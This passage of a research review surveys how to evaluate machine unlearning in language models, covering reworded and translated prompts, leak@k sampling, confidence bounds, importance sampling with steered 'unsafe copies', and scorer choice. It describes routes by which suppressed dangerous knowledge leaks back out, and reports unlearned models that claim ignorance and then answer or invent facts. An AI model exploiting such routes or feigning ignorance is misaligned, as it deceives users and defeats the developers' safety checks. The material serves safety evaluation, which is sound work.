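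A split by sentence can still test whether the model produces the listed facts when prompts are reworded, but it doesn't support any broader claim. The developer also has to decide in advance whether the held-out facts should be removed. For example, if someone asked to remove only Velt's home town, the model should still be able to give the title of her novel.

### Harmless prompts close to the topic

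A model that answers every question with "always" would pass all of these tests. A general exam would expose a failure that severe, but it could miss narrower damage. The model might have stopped naming Prague in any context, or stopped answering questions about novelists. Detecting such damage requires harmless prompts that share words or subject matter with the dangerous ones, such as "Which river runs through Prague?" or a question about another novelist's childhood. For a weapon recipe, they could be questions about safely storing the same chemicals.

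Suppose two unlearned models both give dangerous answers to 5% of the held-out dangerous prompts, down from 90%. One still answers 88% of the nearby harmless questions correctly, and the other only 30%. A developer who tested only dangerous prompts would see no difference between them, and they could also have the same score on a mathematics exam.

### Rewordings that survive unlearning

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Similar Samples*, tested rewordings of text that is dangerous in the ordinary sense. They took 50 question-answer pairs from a dataset used in alignment research, on subjects such as sabotaging a neighbour's car, and had a language model write 50 rewordings of each. They fine-tuned several models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on these 2,550 pairs and 2,450 others. They then unlearned the original pairs with eight methods, including forms of gradient ascent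 and NPO, and asked the models the reworded questions.

In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, seven of the eight unlearning methods left the model's answers closer to the reworded training answers than they had been before fine-tuning. The eighth removed the overlap but also destroyed the model's basic ability to answer. Models trained with the rewordings also usually gave more of the original answer after unlearning than models trained without them.

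The forget set was too narrow in these cases, so the results don't show that the methods failed at the task they were given. The rewordings stayed in the training data, and even a reference model trained without the originals would have learned from them. In the team's experiments with image classifiers, a target image was still recoverable after full retraining without it if altered copies stayed in the training set.

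A further experiment avoids this problem. Xu and colleagues trained models on the original pairs without the rewordings, and used the rewordings only as test questions. Unlearning reduced overlap with the expected answers, but the overlap was still higher than before fine-tuning. They conclude that unlearning one wording is unlikely to affect similar test questions. But the scores did fall, so it is more accurate to call the effect incomplete. The scores also measured shared words, not whether an answer would help someone do harm.

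The team got better results by unlearning each original together with several new rewordings while adding random noise to the model's internal vectors. Overlap on the test rewordings fell to about its level before fine-tuning, and general performance changed little. But the rewordings used for unlearning and testing came from the same original pairs, so the data was split by sentence. The result supports a claim about those answers in new words, but not about dangerous requests outside the list.

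### The same fact in another language

Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, built a benchmark covering 174 combinations of language and script, mainly by translating TOFU and a similar dataset. They fine-tuned models from three families in one language at a time, using 27 languages, and then unlearned the facts in the same language. For each question, they computed the probability per token of the correct answer, which is exp(−loss), and compared it with a reference model:

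removal = (P before unlearning − P after) / (P before unlearning − P in the reference model)

Each run stopped when removal in the training language reached 95%. Without this rule, a method could appear to remove a fact from every language by destroying the model.

| Measure | SimNPO (a variant of NPO) | Gradient difference | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal, same language | 97.2% | 99.7% | 100.2% |
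| Removal, question in another language | 91.0% | 96.4% | 91.1% |
| Removal, question and answer in another language | 81.8% | 110.5% | 63.5% |
| Other languages with at least 90% removal | 30.0% | 71.1% | 18.0% |
| Access left in the worst language | 49.2% | 26.2% | 75.4% |

Gradient difference reached the most languages, but a removal above 100% means it made the answers less likely than in a model that had never seen them, so some of its success may be over-suppression. The percentages can also make the remaining risk look larger than it is. Fine-tuning raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 0.82 in the training language, but by only 0.09 when both question and answer were in another language. Even if a large share of that 0.09 remains, it may be little in absolute terms.

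In one of the clearer individual cases, the team made a model unlearn an author's genre using Hindi questions written in the Latin alphabet. The probability of the answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001. When they asked the same question in the native Hindi script, the probability fell only from 0.984 to 0.955. After unlearning, the loss on the answer was above 6.9 nats per token in the Latin alphabet and 0.05 in the native script. Wording also mattered within English. One unlearned model gave an author's name a probability of 0.827 after a request beginning "Tell me" and 0.621 after a direct question.

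After using SimNPO to unlearn the facts in three of six languages, the team also had a language model judge the generated answers. With the comparison sets of languages, 27% to 29% of the answers gave the full fact and 51% to 52% gave at least part of it. These averages include the three languages used for unlearning, where removal of the listed answers had already reached the 95% threshold.

Unlearning in all the languages did more damage to retained facts and to multilingual generation in these experiments, so the team instead developed a way to choose three languages, based on how similarly the model represents harmless text and its translations. In tests on new TOFU forget sets, this left average access in the other languages 7.8% to 27.3% lower than the average over all possible choices. The share of judged answers that gave the fact in full fell to 25–26%.

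### New text derived from the forget set

A developer who wants to remove a whole novel or a field of hazardous biology also needs test text whose content goes beyond the forget set. In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) first used fan fiction for this. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 12 fantasy novels and their fan fiction, then used NPO to unlearn one of the novels. They scored that novel's fan fiction with Min-K%, which uses the probabilities of a sentence's least likely tokens to estimate whether the model was trained on it. The less similar a sentence was to the novel in the model's internal representation, the less forgotten it appeared.

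Jia and colleagues treat this as a failure of the measure, because fan fiction depends on the novel. But the model had also trained on the fan fiction, which the forget set didn't include, so a test for training data should flag those sentences.

For their main experiments, they generated new sentences instead:

1. They fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the forget set.
2. The original model continued a sentence from the forget set and then repeatedly rephrased the result. The procedure favoured words that the fine-tuned copy found likely and pushed the sentence away from the forget set in the model's internal representation.
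3. They kept a sentence if it was fluent, if fine-tuning had made it clearly more probable, and if it was far enough from the forget set. The required distance was 1.5 times the average between a forget-set sentence and its 100 nearest neighbours.

They did this for three models and three forget sets: a novel, toxic comments, and the hazardous biology texts from WMDP. After unlearning with NPO or RMU, they applied seven common measures to 100 new sentences and to samples from the forget set, making 126 comparisons. The average scores differed by more than half a standard deviation in 61.1% of them. That figure counts differences in both directions, which the full results separate:

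| Forget set | New sentences appear less forgotten | New sentences appear more forgotten | Smaller difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 38 | 0 | 4 |
| Toxic comments | 15 | 2 | 25 |
| Hazardous biology | 15 | 7 | 20 |

The effect is strong for the novel but much less consistent for the two forget sets that resemble dangerous text. None of the seven measures counts dangerous answers. Most use token probabilities, and one measures how closely the model can reproduce a sentence under an optimised prompt. Some of the difference may have existed before unlearning, because machine-written sentences tend to be easy for models to predict. Comparing each sentence's score before and after unlearning would help separate this existing difference from the effect of unlearning.

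Jia and colleagues designed the procedure to expose unreliable measures, and they warn that an unsound measure can still pass it. For future tests, they recommend an external dataset in which many examples imply the same piece of knowledge. Researchers could split such a dataset by fact.

### How the choice of forget set changes the result

Someone who asks a developer to stop a model reciting a song doesn't normally supply a forget set, the text to be unlearned. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) studies how to choose that text, using CleanSlate, a benchmark of 4,616 hit songs and 50 books. A single work can be scattered across the training data. Text from "Never Gonna Give You Up" appears in at least 147 documents of one training corpus, and online it appears even in computer code and a sandwich review.

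For each of six models, the team selected 50 works that the model could partly recite. They built forget sets with three search methods that look for matching text in large collections. A fourth kind of forget set contained every short passage from the works themselves, and the test used these same passages. The team unlearned each forget set with SimNPO and counted the passages that the model still had at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of continuing exactly.

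| Forget set | Fewer recitable passages, requested works | Fewer recitable passages, other works | Questions about the works (points) | General exams (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search results, range of three methods | 20.5–21.6% | 23.4–26.2% | −1.1 to −1.5 | −0.4 to −1.0 |
| The test passages themselves | 99.4% | 86.3% | −6.5 | −5.5 |

On average, the search-based forget sets suppressed other works slightly more than the requested ones. Using the test passages as the forget set almost eliminated recitation of the requested works, but it also eliminated most recitation of works that nobody had asked to remove. The average also does not show the severe damage to some abilities. Llama 3.1 8B lost 37.6 percentage points on a reasoning exam, and Qwen3 8B lost 21.9 points on questions about the songs and books.

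The outcome depended just as much on the unlearning method. Averaged over three models, the same search-based forget sets reduced recitation of the requested works by 10.5% with SimNPO, 32.8% with RMU and 98.2% with UNDIAL, which trains a model on adjusted versions of its own predictions. With the test passages as the forget set, UNDIAL suppressed every requested passage and left the average exam score almost unchanged. So the damage to general ability was avoidable, but no combination in the study achieved strong suppression without also suppressing many other works. The forget sets are harder to compare than the methods because they differed in size, and so in the number of training steps. All the counts cover only exact wording.

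The 99.4% doesn't measure suppression on held-out prompts, because the training and test passages were the same. The 86.3% does show suppression spreading to works outside the forget set. A publisher who asked about one book would consider this collateral damage, but a developer who wants the model to stop reciting any lyrics would consider it a success. Similarly, a developer with a list of 50 weapon recipes would want suppression to extend to recipes not on the list, but not to a student's chemistry homework. Deciding in advance which prompts should be suppressed and which should not prevents the developer from relabelling collateral damage as success after seeing the results.

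### Whether the prompts that users send are enough

Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, argue that success on one set of prompts is weak evidence that other routes to the same information are blocked. They distinguish behavioural forgetting, where a model appears to forget under a particular test, from inaccessibility, where no method in a stated range can recover the information. One route that still works refutes a claim of inaccessibility, while failure to recover the information by many routes supports the claim without proving it. They propose testing first with the original prompts, then with variants that preserve their meaning, such as paraphrases and translations, and finally with deliberate attacks, including further training.

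Their own evidence comes from a version of TOFU in five languages. They unlearned 20 authors in Llama 3 and counted the result as a pass if the model's scores could not be statistically distinguished from a reference model's (p > 0.1). After unlearning in English, the model passed in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi in the Latin alphabet, but failed in native Hindi script (p = 0.04). After unlearning in native Hindi script, it passed in that script but failed in the other four.

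A failure on this test doesn't establish that the facts remain, because damage to the model can also make it differ from the reference. After the English unlearning, the model's general score in native Hindi fell from 0.41 to 0.28, so damage may account for some of the failure. Lizzo and Heck also acknowledge that they tested only one unlearning method and used fictional facts. The answers that Skow and colleagues judged are stronger evidence for the same argument, because those answers contained the facts.

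A developer might test only the prompts users send, on the grounds that no others matter and that testing every other route takes a lot of resources. Lizzo and Heck argue that this supports only the narrower claim that suppression worked on the chosen prompts. That claim may be enough for the developer. For example, if the aim is to stop a chatbot from insulting people unprompted, a representative sample of real conversations is the most relevant test.

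Even then, the sample has to include rare kinds of prompts. Suppose a model receives a million requests for dangerous text, 990,000 in English and 10,000 in another language. It complies with 0.1% of the English requests and 40% of the others. That makes 990 dangerous answers in English and 4,000 in the other language, an overall rate of about 0.5%. Testing only in English would give a rate of 0.1%, about a fifth of the overall rate.

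The reply is weakest when users are looking for the dangerous text, because they can choose their prompts. Anyone who discovers the second language can get it at a rate of 40%, whatever the average is. Past conversations are also a poor guide to what these users will try next, particularly if they can download the model and avoid the developer's monitoring.

Jia and colleagues say that their derived sentences, which change the content, aren't needed when the goal is to remove exact data points, such as personal details. A developer removing one person's phone number has no reason to test text that merely resembles it. This is compatible with Lizzo and Heck's position on privacy, because they keep the content and change how it is requested, and the number is just as private when someone asks for it in Hindi. For a weapon recipe, both kinds of test are necessary, because a user could ask for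 the listed recipe in another language or for a different recipe that does the same harm.

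## Sampling the model's answers and scoring them

After choosing test prompts, a developer has to decide how many answers to sample for each one and what will label those answers as dangerous or not. Both choices can change the measured result as much as the choice of unlearning method.

### Why one greedy answer is not enough

Suppose a model begins its answer with "Sorry" 30% of the time and then refuses. Otherwise, it begins with one of seven other words, each 10% of the time, and gives dangerous instructions. Greedy decoding picks "Sorry" every time, so a test based on one greedy answer would measure a 0% rate of dangerous answers when the true rate is 70%. If the dangerous answers shared one opening and the refusals had several, the greedy test could overstate the rate instead.

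Reisizadeh and colleagues found both errors in a model that had gone through unlearning with NPO on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. The greedy answer revealed the fact for 19% of the 400 questions, but only 62.4% of sampled answers to those questions did. For the other 81% of questions, 10.7% of sampled answers revealed it. The two errors nearly cancelled out, so the average over all questions was 20.5%, close to the greedy figure. But someone who asked a question from the 81% ten times would often have got the fact.

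The gap can be much larger in models with safety training. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five chat models 313 harmful requests, with no attempt to trick the models into complying. They compared one greedy answer per request with 10,000 samples at temperature 1:

| Model | Harmful greedy answer | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
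|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% of requests | 99.5% of requests |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples also changed which model looked safer. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B at first, but to more of them after about 1,000 samples per request.

With this many samples, even rare mistakes by the judge matter. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests, even if the model never wrote anything harmful. Olmo's rate of 17.9% suggests this judge makes fewer mistakes than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

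### Leak@k

To measure what a persistent user would see, Reisizadeh and colleagues defined leak@k as the expected worst score among k sampled answers to a prompt:

leak@k = expected value of max(S₁, S₂, …, Sₖ)

Each S is a score between 0 and 1 for how much of the unwanted information an answer contains. If the score is yes or no, and each answer leaks with probability p, then leak@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the chance of at least one leak in k attempts.

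A tester doesn't know p. They could draw k answers and check whether any of them leaks, but that gives only a yes or a no for each prompt. It is better to draw a larger number n, count the c answers that leak, and compute

estimated leak@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain no leak.

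For example, suppose two of ten sampled answers leak and the tester wants leak@3. There are 120 ways to choose three answers from ten, and 56 of them include neither leak, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Substituting the observed rate of 20% for p in 1 − (1 − p)³ would give 49%. This second method underestimates leak@3 on average, while counting the groups of three gives an unbiased estimate.

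The same idea works for graded scores. If three answers score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the highest scores in the three possible pairs are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, so the estimate of leak@2 is their mean, 0.77.

Two models with the same average leak rate can have very different values of leak@k. Suppose one model leaks in 10% of its answers to every prompt, while another always leaks on 10% of prompts and never on the rest. Both have a leak@1 of 0.10. At k = 128, the first model is almost certain to leak at least once on every prompt, so its score is nearly 1, while the second model's score is still 0.10. Developers therefore need to report leak@k at several values of k.

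### Results on unlearned models

Reisizadeh and colleagues tested a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on TOFU, Llama 2 7B on the news articles in MUSE, and Zephyr 7B on the biology questions in WMDP. They drew 200 answers per prompt. The table gives the TOFU results at temperature 1 without a top-p cut-off, scored with an entailment model, which predicts whether one text implies another. An answer counts as a leak if it implies the correct answer. The last column is the average score on questions about authors that the model should still remember.

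| Model | 1 sample | 8 samples | 32 samples | 128 samples | Retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.791 | 0.886 | 0.369 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.508 | 0.622 | 0.382 |
| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.725 | 0.835 | 0.364 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.629 | 0.745 | 0.369 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.437 | 0.552 | 0.350 |
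| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.204 | 0.372 | 0.602 | 0.377 |
| PMC | 0.010 | 0.047 | 0.096 | 0.149 | 0.235 |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.019 | 0.041 | 0.397 |

BLUR-NPO is a version of NPO that ranks the forget and retain objectives instead of adding them. LoUK is another published unlearning method. PMC (Partial Model Collapse) trains a model on its own best-scoring samples. RULE is the team's own method.

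NPO's score rises from 0.206 with one sample to 0.745 with 128. If every question had leaked at the same rate of 20.6%, the score would have reached 0.84 after eight samples. The measured score was 0.476, so some questions leaked often and others rarely. LoUK would look excellent in a test with one sample, but after 128 its score is close to the retrained model's.

These figures have little sampling noise. When the team repeated an evaluation 25 times with new random seeds, the standard deviation was 0.001 at one sample and 0.007 at 128. Every run used the same questions, so other questions could still give different results.

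The decoding settings also affected leakage. With top-p at 0.2, leakage on TOFU stayed nearly flat as the number of samples grew, even at a temperature of 1. With the temperature at 0.2 and no top-p cut-off, leakage rose clearly with more samples. On the news articles, both settings affected leakage, but top-p still had the larger effect.

This is partly because 0.2 is a much stricter setting for top-p than for temperature. If three possible tokens have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, top-p at 0.2 keeps only the first, which is the same as greedy decoding. A temperature of 0.2 changes the probabilities to 91.9%, 7.1% and 0.9%. If a model faced ten such choices in a row, 57% of its answers would include at least one token other than the most likely one. A developer who controls the decoding rule can therefore reduce leaks with a strict top-p, but someone who has downloaded the model can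 remove that limit.

Sampling one unlikely token can be enough for a model to produce the rest of an answer. One of the news questions asked for the price of a practical driving test in Northern Ireland, which is £45.50. In the samples that gave this price, an unlearned model assigned an average probability of only 0.18 to the digit 4 after the pound sign, but 0.86 to a digit near the end. However, only two of the 500 samples gave the price, and the last digits of a price are easy for any model to guess.

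### Whether a match is a leak

The retrained model had never seen the forgotten authors, so it had nothing about them to leak, but its score still rose from 0.169 to 0.622. The increase came from correct guesses, scoring errors, or both.

Random scorer mistakes can't explain the whole row. If the scorer wrongly accepted 0.76% of answers, that by itself would produce a score of 0.622 after 128 samples but only 0.0076 after one. The measured score after one sample is 0.169, so many answers either matched by guesswork or contained something the scorer repeatedly misread. Guessing is plausible because TOFU asks about things like an author's genre, where a model can soon guess all the common answers.

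The scorer may also reject correct answers. Only 34.3% of the original model's greedy answers counted as matches, although that model had trained on the correct answers. Either the original model had learned them poorly, or the entailment model was too strict.

"Leakage" is therefore the wrong word for the raw score, and "match rate" would be more accurate. The evidence that a model still holds the information meant to be forgotten is the amount by which its match rate exceeds the retrained model's. With one sample, this excess is 0.119 for the original model and 0.037 for NPO. With 128 samples, it is 0.264 for the original model and 0.123 for NPO. By this rough measure, NPO removed about 69% of the excess with one sample and 53% with 128.

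Sampling doesn't always make unlearning look worse by this standard. NPO's match rate was 19.0% under greedy decoding and 20.5% under sampling, while the retrained model's rose from 8.3% to 16.8%. The gap shrank from 10.7 points to 3.7, mainly because the retrained model produced more correct guesses when its answers could vary more.

Individual questions can be more convincing than the averages when the answer is hard to guess. In one, the models had to give the full name of an author born in Tel Aviv on a given date. At a temperature of 0.2, the retrained model's worst answer in 128 still had the wrong name, while the NPO model produced the correct one, "Moshe Ben-David".

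The harm determines how much the source of a match matters. A company that must delete a person's records has to know whether the model still contains them, so it should compare the model's match rate with the retrained model's. For a weapon recipe, a correct guess is as dangerous as a remembered fact, so a developer may want a match rate well below the retrained model's.

### Training on the answers that match

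RULE, short for Robust Unlearning under Leak@k, searches the model's own samples for answers that still match and adds them to the forget set. On TOFU, it works as follows:

1. The developer unlearns the original forget set with an existing method, such as gradient difference.
2. The model writes 20 answers to each forget-set question and 5 to each retain-set question.
3. The entailment model picks out the answers that match the correct ones. Those to forget-set questions join the forget set, and those to retain-set questions join the retain set.
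4. The developer trains the model on the larger sets for five epochs (passes through the data), then repeats steps 2 to 4 until there have been three rounds.

The whole process took about two hours. Like the bootstrapping method of Li and colleagues, RULE adds sampled answers to the forget set, but it selects them with the scorer instead of by the model's confidence.

In their ICML 2026 abstract, Reisizadeh and colleagues call RULE an initial step, but they also describe its result on TOFU as no leakage. RULE's score of 0.041 after 128 samples is very low, but it still means a question has about a 4% chance of producing a match. The test also used the same questions and scorer as training, so it doesn't show how well the suppression extends to held-out prompts.

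The experiment on news articles is a harder test because GPT-4o wrote new questions for training, and the team checked that none overlapped with the test questions. RULE's score, this time based on word overlap with the correct answer, was 0.15 with one sample and 0.68 with 128, compared with 0.23 and 0.94 for plain NPO. The average score on retained news was 0.20 with RULE, compared with 0.32 for the original model and 0.30 with NPO. The two benchmarks differ in too many ways to attribute the weaker result to the new questions alone, but the news result is the better guide to how RULE performs on questions it wasn't trained on.

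### Upper bounds from a limited number of samples

When none of the sampled answers leaks, estimated leak@k is zero for every k, although the true rate may be higher. A confidence bound shows how high it could still be. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) proposes four bounds that make no assumptions about the shape of the model's output distribution. They bound the chance that an answer leaks at all, the chance that its score exceeds a given level, the average score, and the standard deviation of the scores.

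For yes-or-no scores, the bound is the highest leak rate that would still be reasonably compatible with the number of leaks in the sample. For graded scores, the chance that the next answer scores above x is, with confidence 1 − α, at most

(share of samples scoring above x) + √[ln(1/α) / (2n)]

The team drew 1,024 samples per question and set α to 0.01, which gives 99% confidence. The added term is then 0.047, so this bound can't fall below 4.7% even for a perfect result. If the developer instead fixes a threshold in advance and counts answers above it as leaks, the yes-or-no bound is 0.45% when none leak.

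They applied the yes-or-no bound to a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. They counted an answer as a leak if it contained a keyword from the correct answer. Greedy decoding suggested that the model had forgotten the books, but for 38% of the questions, the upper bound on the chance of a leak was above 10%. With 1,024 samples, a bound of 10% corresponds to an observed rate of about 8%, so the model leaked in more than about 8% of its answers to each of these questions. Some of these leaks may have been lucky guesses, which the keyword test can't distinguish from remembered answers.

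Scholten and colleagues also tried to make sampled answers safer by adding an entropy penalty to NPO. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the next token. Lowering it on forget-set questions keeps samples close to the greedy answer, while a second term keeps answers to other questions varied. In their TOFU experiments, which measured word overlap, the method sharply reduced the spread of the scores. But it helps only if the greedy answer is safe, because a model that gives the same dangerous answer every time also has low entropy. When Reisizadeh and colleagues tested the penalty with the entailment scorer, the match rate rose from 0.246 with one sample to 0.764 with 128, slightly worse than plain NPO.

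For a test that finds no dangerous answers, the bound reduces to a simple rule. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent samples are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

95% upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The last column below shows how many dangerous answers a developer should expect at that upper bound if people use the model 10 million times:

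| Clean samples | 95% upper bound on the rate | Dangerous answers in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

If a test of 3,000 samples finds no dangerous answers, the model could still produce anywhere from zero to 10,000 of them.

The bound applies only to the prompts and the decoding rule in the test. Drawing 3,000 answers to one prompt gives a bound for that prompt and no information about any other. Drawing one answer to each of 3,000 randomly chosen user prompts gives a bound on the average rate across users, but a few prompts could still produce a dangerous answer every time. The calculation also assumes that the samples are independent and that the judge misses no dangerous answers, and in practice it needs a correction for each assumption.

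### Estimating rarer outputs

Drawing and judging 30 million answers is too expensive for most developers. One alternative is importance sampling, which draws from a distribution that produces the rare event more often and then corrects for the difference. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer with probability 0.0001, and an altered copy gives it with probability 0.2. The answer has a 95% chance of never appearing in 500 samples from the original model, but it appears about 100 times in 500 samples from the altered copy. Each appearance is weighted by 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005, so the weighted total is about 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives about 0.0001, the original probability.

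Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated probabilities over random prompts rather than over sampled answers. They used greedy decoding and asked how often a random input would make a chosen token the most probable next token. Their models had only one to four layers, so they could find the true probabilities by running more than 4 billion random inputs. They chose tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model. With that budget, plain sampling usually returns zero whether the true probability is one in a million or one in a billion.

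Importance sampling gave the best estimates. It searched for inputs that favoured the chosen token, so it fails if the search finds none. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried extrapolating from the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs. One version splits each activation vector into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and recombines them across inputs, so that 65,536 real runs yield about 4 billion artificial vectors. This version was more accurate than plain sampling but less accurate than importance sampling. None of these results involves a whole dangerous answer or a model of useful size.

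Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole answers from chat models. They made an unsafe copy of each model by adding a steering vector to its activations, which made it less likely to refuse. If the copy differs too much from the original, a few samples with very large weights can dominate the estimate. To keep the two close, they blended the copy's token probabilities with the original's and switched back to the original model after the opening tokens. They chose the steering strength, the blend and the switching point with a search on 10% of the requests.

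On the same harmful requests as before, 1,000 samples from the unsafe copy gave roughly the same estimates as 10,000 from the original. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and the team reports that 500 can be enough to estimate a probability near 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts in two of the models, and it helped most when the behaviour was rare.

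However, the comparison covered only requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples had produced at least one harmful answer. Some of the reported estimates, including one of 5 in a trillion, are far below the rates this comparison could check, and the experiment doesn't confirm them. An estimate can also be much too low if the unsafe copy rarely produces some kind of harmful answer that the original model does give. The method needs access to the model's weights, so an outside tester who can only send prompts can't use it.

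Estimates that needed less compute let the team test how much the wording of a request matters. They had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about 1 in a million, but for the rewording with the highest estimate it was 19%. Plain sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers. A bound for one wording therefore can't be treated as a bound for every wording of the request.

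### Forecasting the worst prompt

A developer can also use a much smaller test to try to predict how risky the worst prompt from users will be. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the probability p that each test prompt produces the unwanted behaviour. They convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the number of prompts. They then extend the line to predict the highest p in a larger set of prompts.

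This means −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the one-in-100 prompt has a p of 1 in a million, so −ln p is 13.8, and the one-in-1,000 prompt has a p of 1 in 10,000, so −ln p is 9.2, which makes the factor two thirds. The forecast of −ln p for the worst of 10,000 prompts is then 6.1, or a p of about 1 in 460. For the worst of 100,000 it is 4.1, or a p of about 1 in 60, which is far higher than p would have been for any of the 1,000 test prompts.

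The method was tested on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, with 100,000 requests generated for each. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions. Forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across the main set of tests, the method underestimated the worst prompt 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

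For most of these tests, p was the probability of one fixed sentence containing the information, or of a keyword within it. Computing this probability takes one pass through the model, but it is the same quantity as the loss on a fixed text, and it leaves out every other way of giving the instructions. The forecast also depends on only ten prompts and assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts.

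Angell and colleagues used their estimates of the chance of any harmful answer instead of the fixed sentence. They split 7,725 reworded requests at random, used 30% to predict the highest risk in the other 70%, and found close agreement. Rewordings of the same request ended up on both sides of the split, so the result supports forecasts about new wordings of familiar requests, but not about new kinds of request.

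### Choosing a scorer

All of these rates depend on the scorer that labels the answers. Word overlap takes little compute and works when the secret is a short string, but most of the words in a full sentence may be irrelevant. Reisizadeh and colleagues give an example from TOFU, where the correct answer was that Carmen Montenegro mainly writes historical fiction, and a model wrongly replied that she mainly writes fantasy. The reply's word overlap with the correct answer was 0.8 out of 1, and the similarity between their sentence embeddings, which are vectors meant to represent meaning, was 0.83. A reply to another question gave the right fact in different words and had an embedding similarity of 0.87, so no sensible threshold would reliably separate the two cases. The entailment model and a language-model judge labelled both replies correctly.

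| Scorer | What it checks | Answers it can miss | Answers it can wrongly flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Words shared with a known answer | The same fact in new words | The same sentence with a different fact |
| Embedding similarity | Closeness in overall meaning | A short fact inside a long answer | A wrong answer on the same topic |
| Entailment | Whether the answer implies the known one | An answer with the secret but not the minor details | Text that the model misreads as implying it |
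| Toxicity or harm classifier | Resemblance to labelled examples | Harm in an unfamiliar style | A refusal that repeats the harmful words |
| Language-model judge | Whatever its instructions ask for | Technical content it doesn't understand | Related background that gives no real help |

The first three need a known answer to compare with, so they suit forget sets but not open-ended dangerous text, which a harm classifier can score without one. Scholten and colleagues used a classifier on three models' answers to harmful requests from the benchmark JailbreakBench, and again greedy decoding understated the risk. A classifier usually returns a probability or a grade, so the generation rate depends on the cut-off for counting an answer as harmful. Angell and colleagues used a judge with five grades from 0 to 1 and counted 0.75 and above as harmful. With a cut-off of 0.5, their rates would have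 been the same or higher.

A language-model judge is the most flexible option, and what it measures depends largely on its instructions. For TOFU, Reisizadeh and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini only whether the reply conveyed the essential information. For WMDP's questions on hazardous biology, they asked a stronger reasoning model to assign one of three grades. The middle grade, which they count as an implicit leak, is for replies containing relevant knowledge that doesn't directly support the correct answer. A textbook summary could earn that grade without helping anyone do harm. A developer who wants to measure practical help would need to tell the judge explicitly to assess it, and compare a sample of the judge's labels with those of human experts.

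### When gibberish and avoidance pass as success

Even a perfect judge of dangerous content will rate a broken model as safe. On WMDP, the NPO model's accuracy stayed at 26%, close to guessing among four options, for every number of samples and every decoding rule. This looks like complete and stable forgetting. When Reisizadeh and colleagues let the model answer freely, it wrote gibberish, and the judge again found no leaks. Some answers were mostly placeholder symbols, and one drifted into a request for a product description of a kitchen appliance.

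To see what the model was doing in the multiple-choice test, the team added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer":

| Model | Chose one of the four original options | Chose "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6% | 12.4% |
| RMU | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| NPO | 5.9%* | 94.2% |

*The published shares add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding.

They describe this as over-forgetting, because NPO avoids the four biology answers. The test picked the option whose full text the model gave the highest probability. If unlearning had made all biological text improbable, an ordinary English sentence would be picked regardless of its meaning. The result therefore doesn't show that the model recognises its ignorance.

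*Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) includes a control for this kind of problem. The team first offered "I don't know" as an extra option, then replaced it with an irrelevant sentence about liking the weather in California. A model that chooses the option for its meaning should stop choosing it after the change. Models unlearned with methods related to gradient ascent often chose the extra option in both versions. When the team shuffled the order of the options, the rates fell towards chance, so the models had mostly been responding to the option's position.

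Their wider aim was to distinguish honest from dishonest ignorance. They call a model honest about forgotten material if it no longer has the knowledge and answers that it doesn't know each time it is asked. It is dishonest if it invents an answer, or if it claims not to know and then answers. After RMU, for example, a model made up a description of Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew because of heart risks.

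The team tested nine methods and found that none met the standard. A high refusal rate was not enough, because one method that trains models to say "I don't know" left much of the knowledge in place. Its model refused many open questions but still did well on the multiple-choice test. They call this masked knowledge. To check whether refusals last, they asked a follow-up question after each one and computed

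refusal rate after two rounds = (share refused at first) × (share of those refused again)

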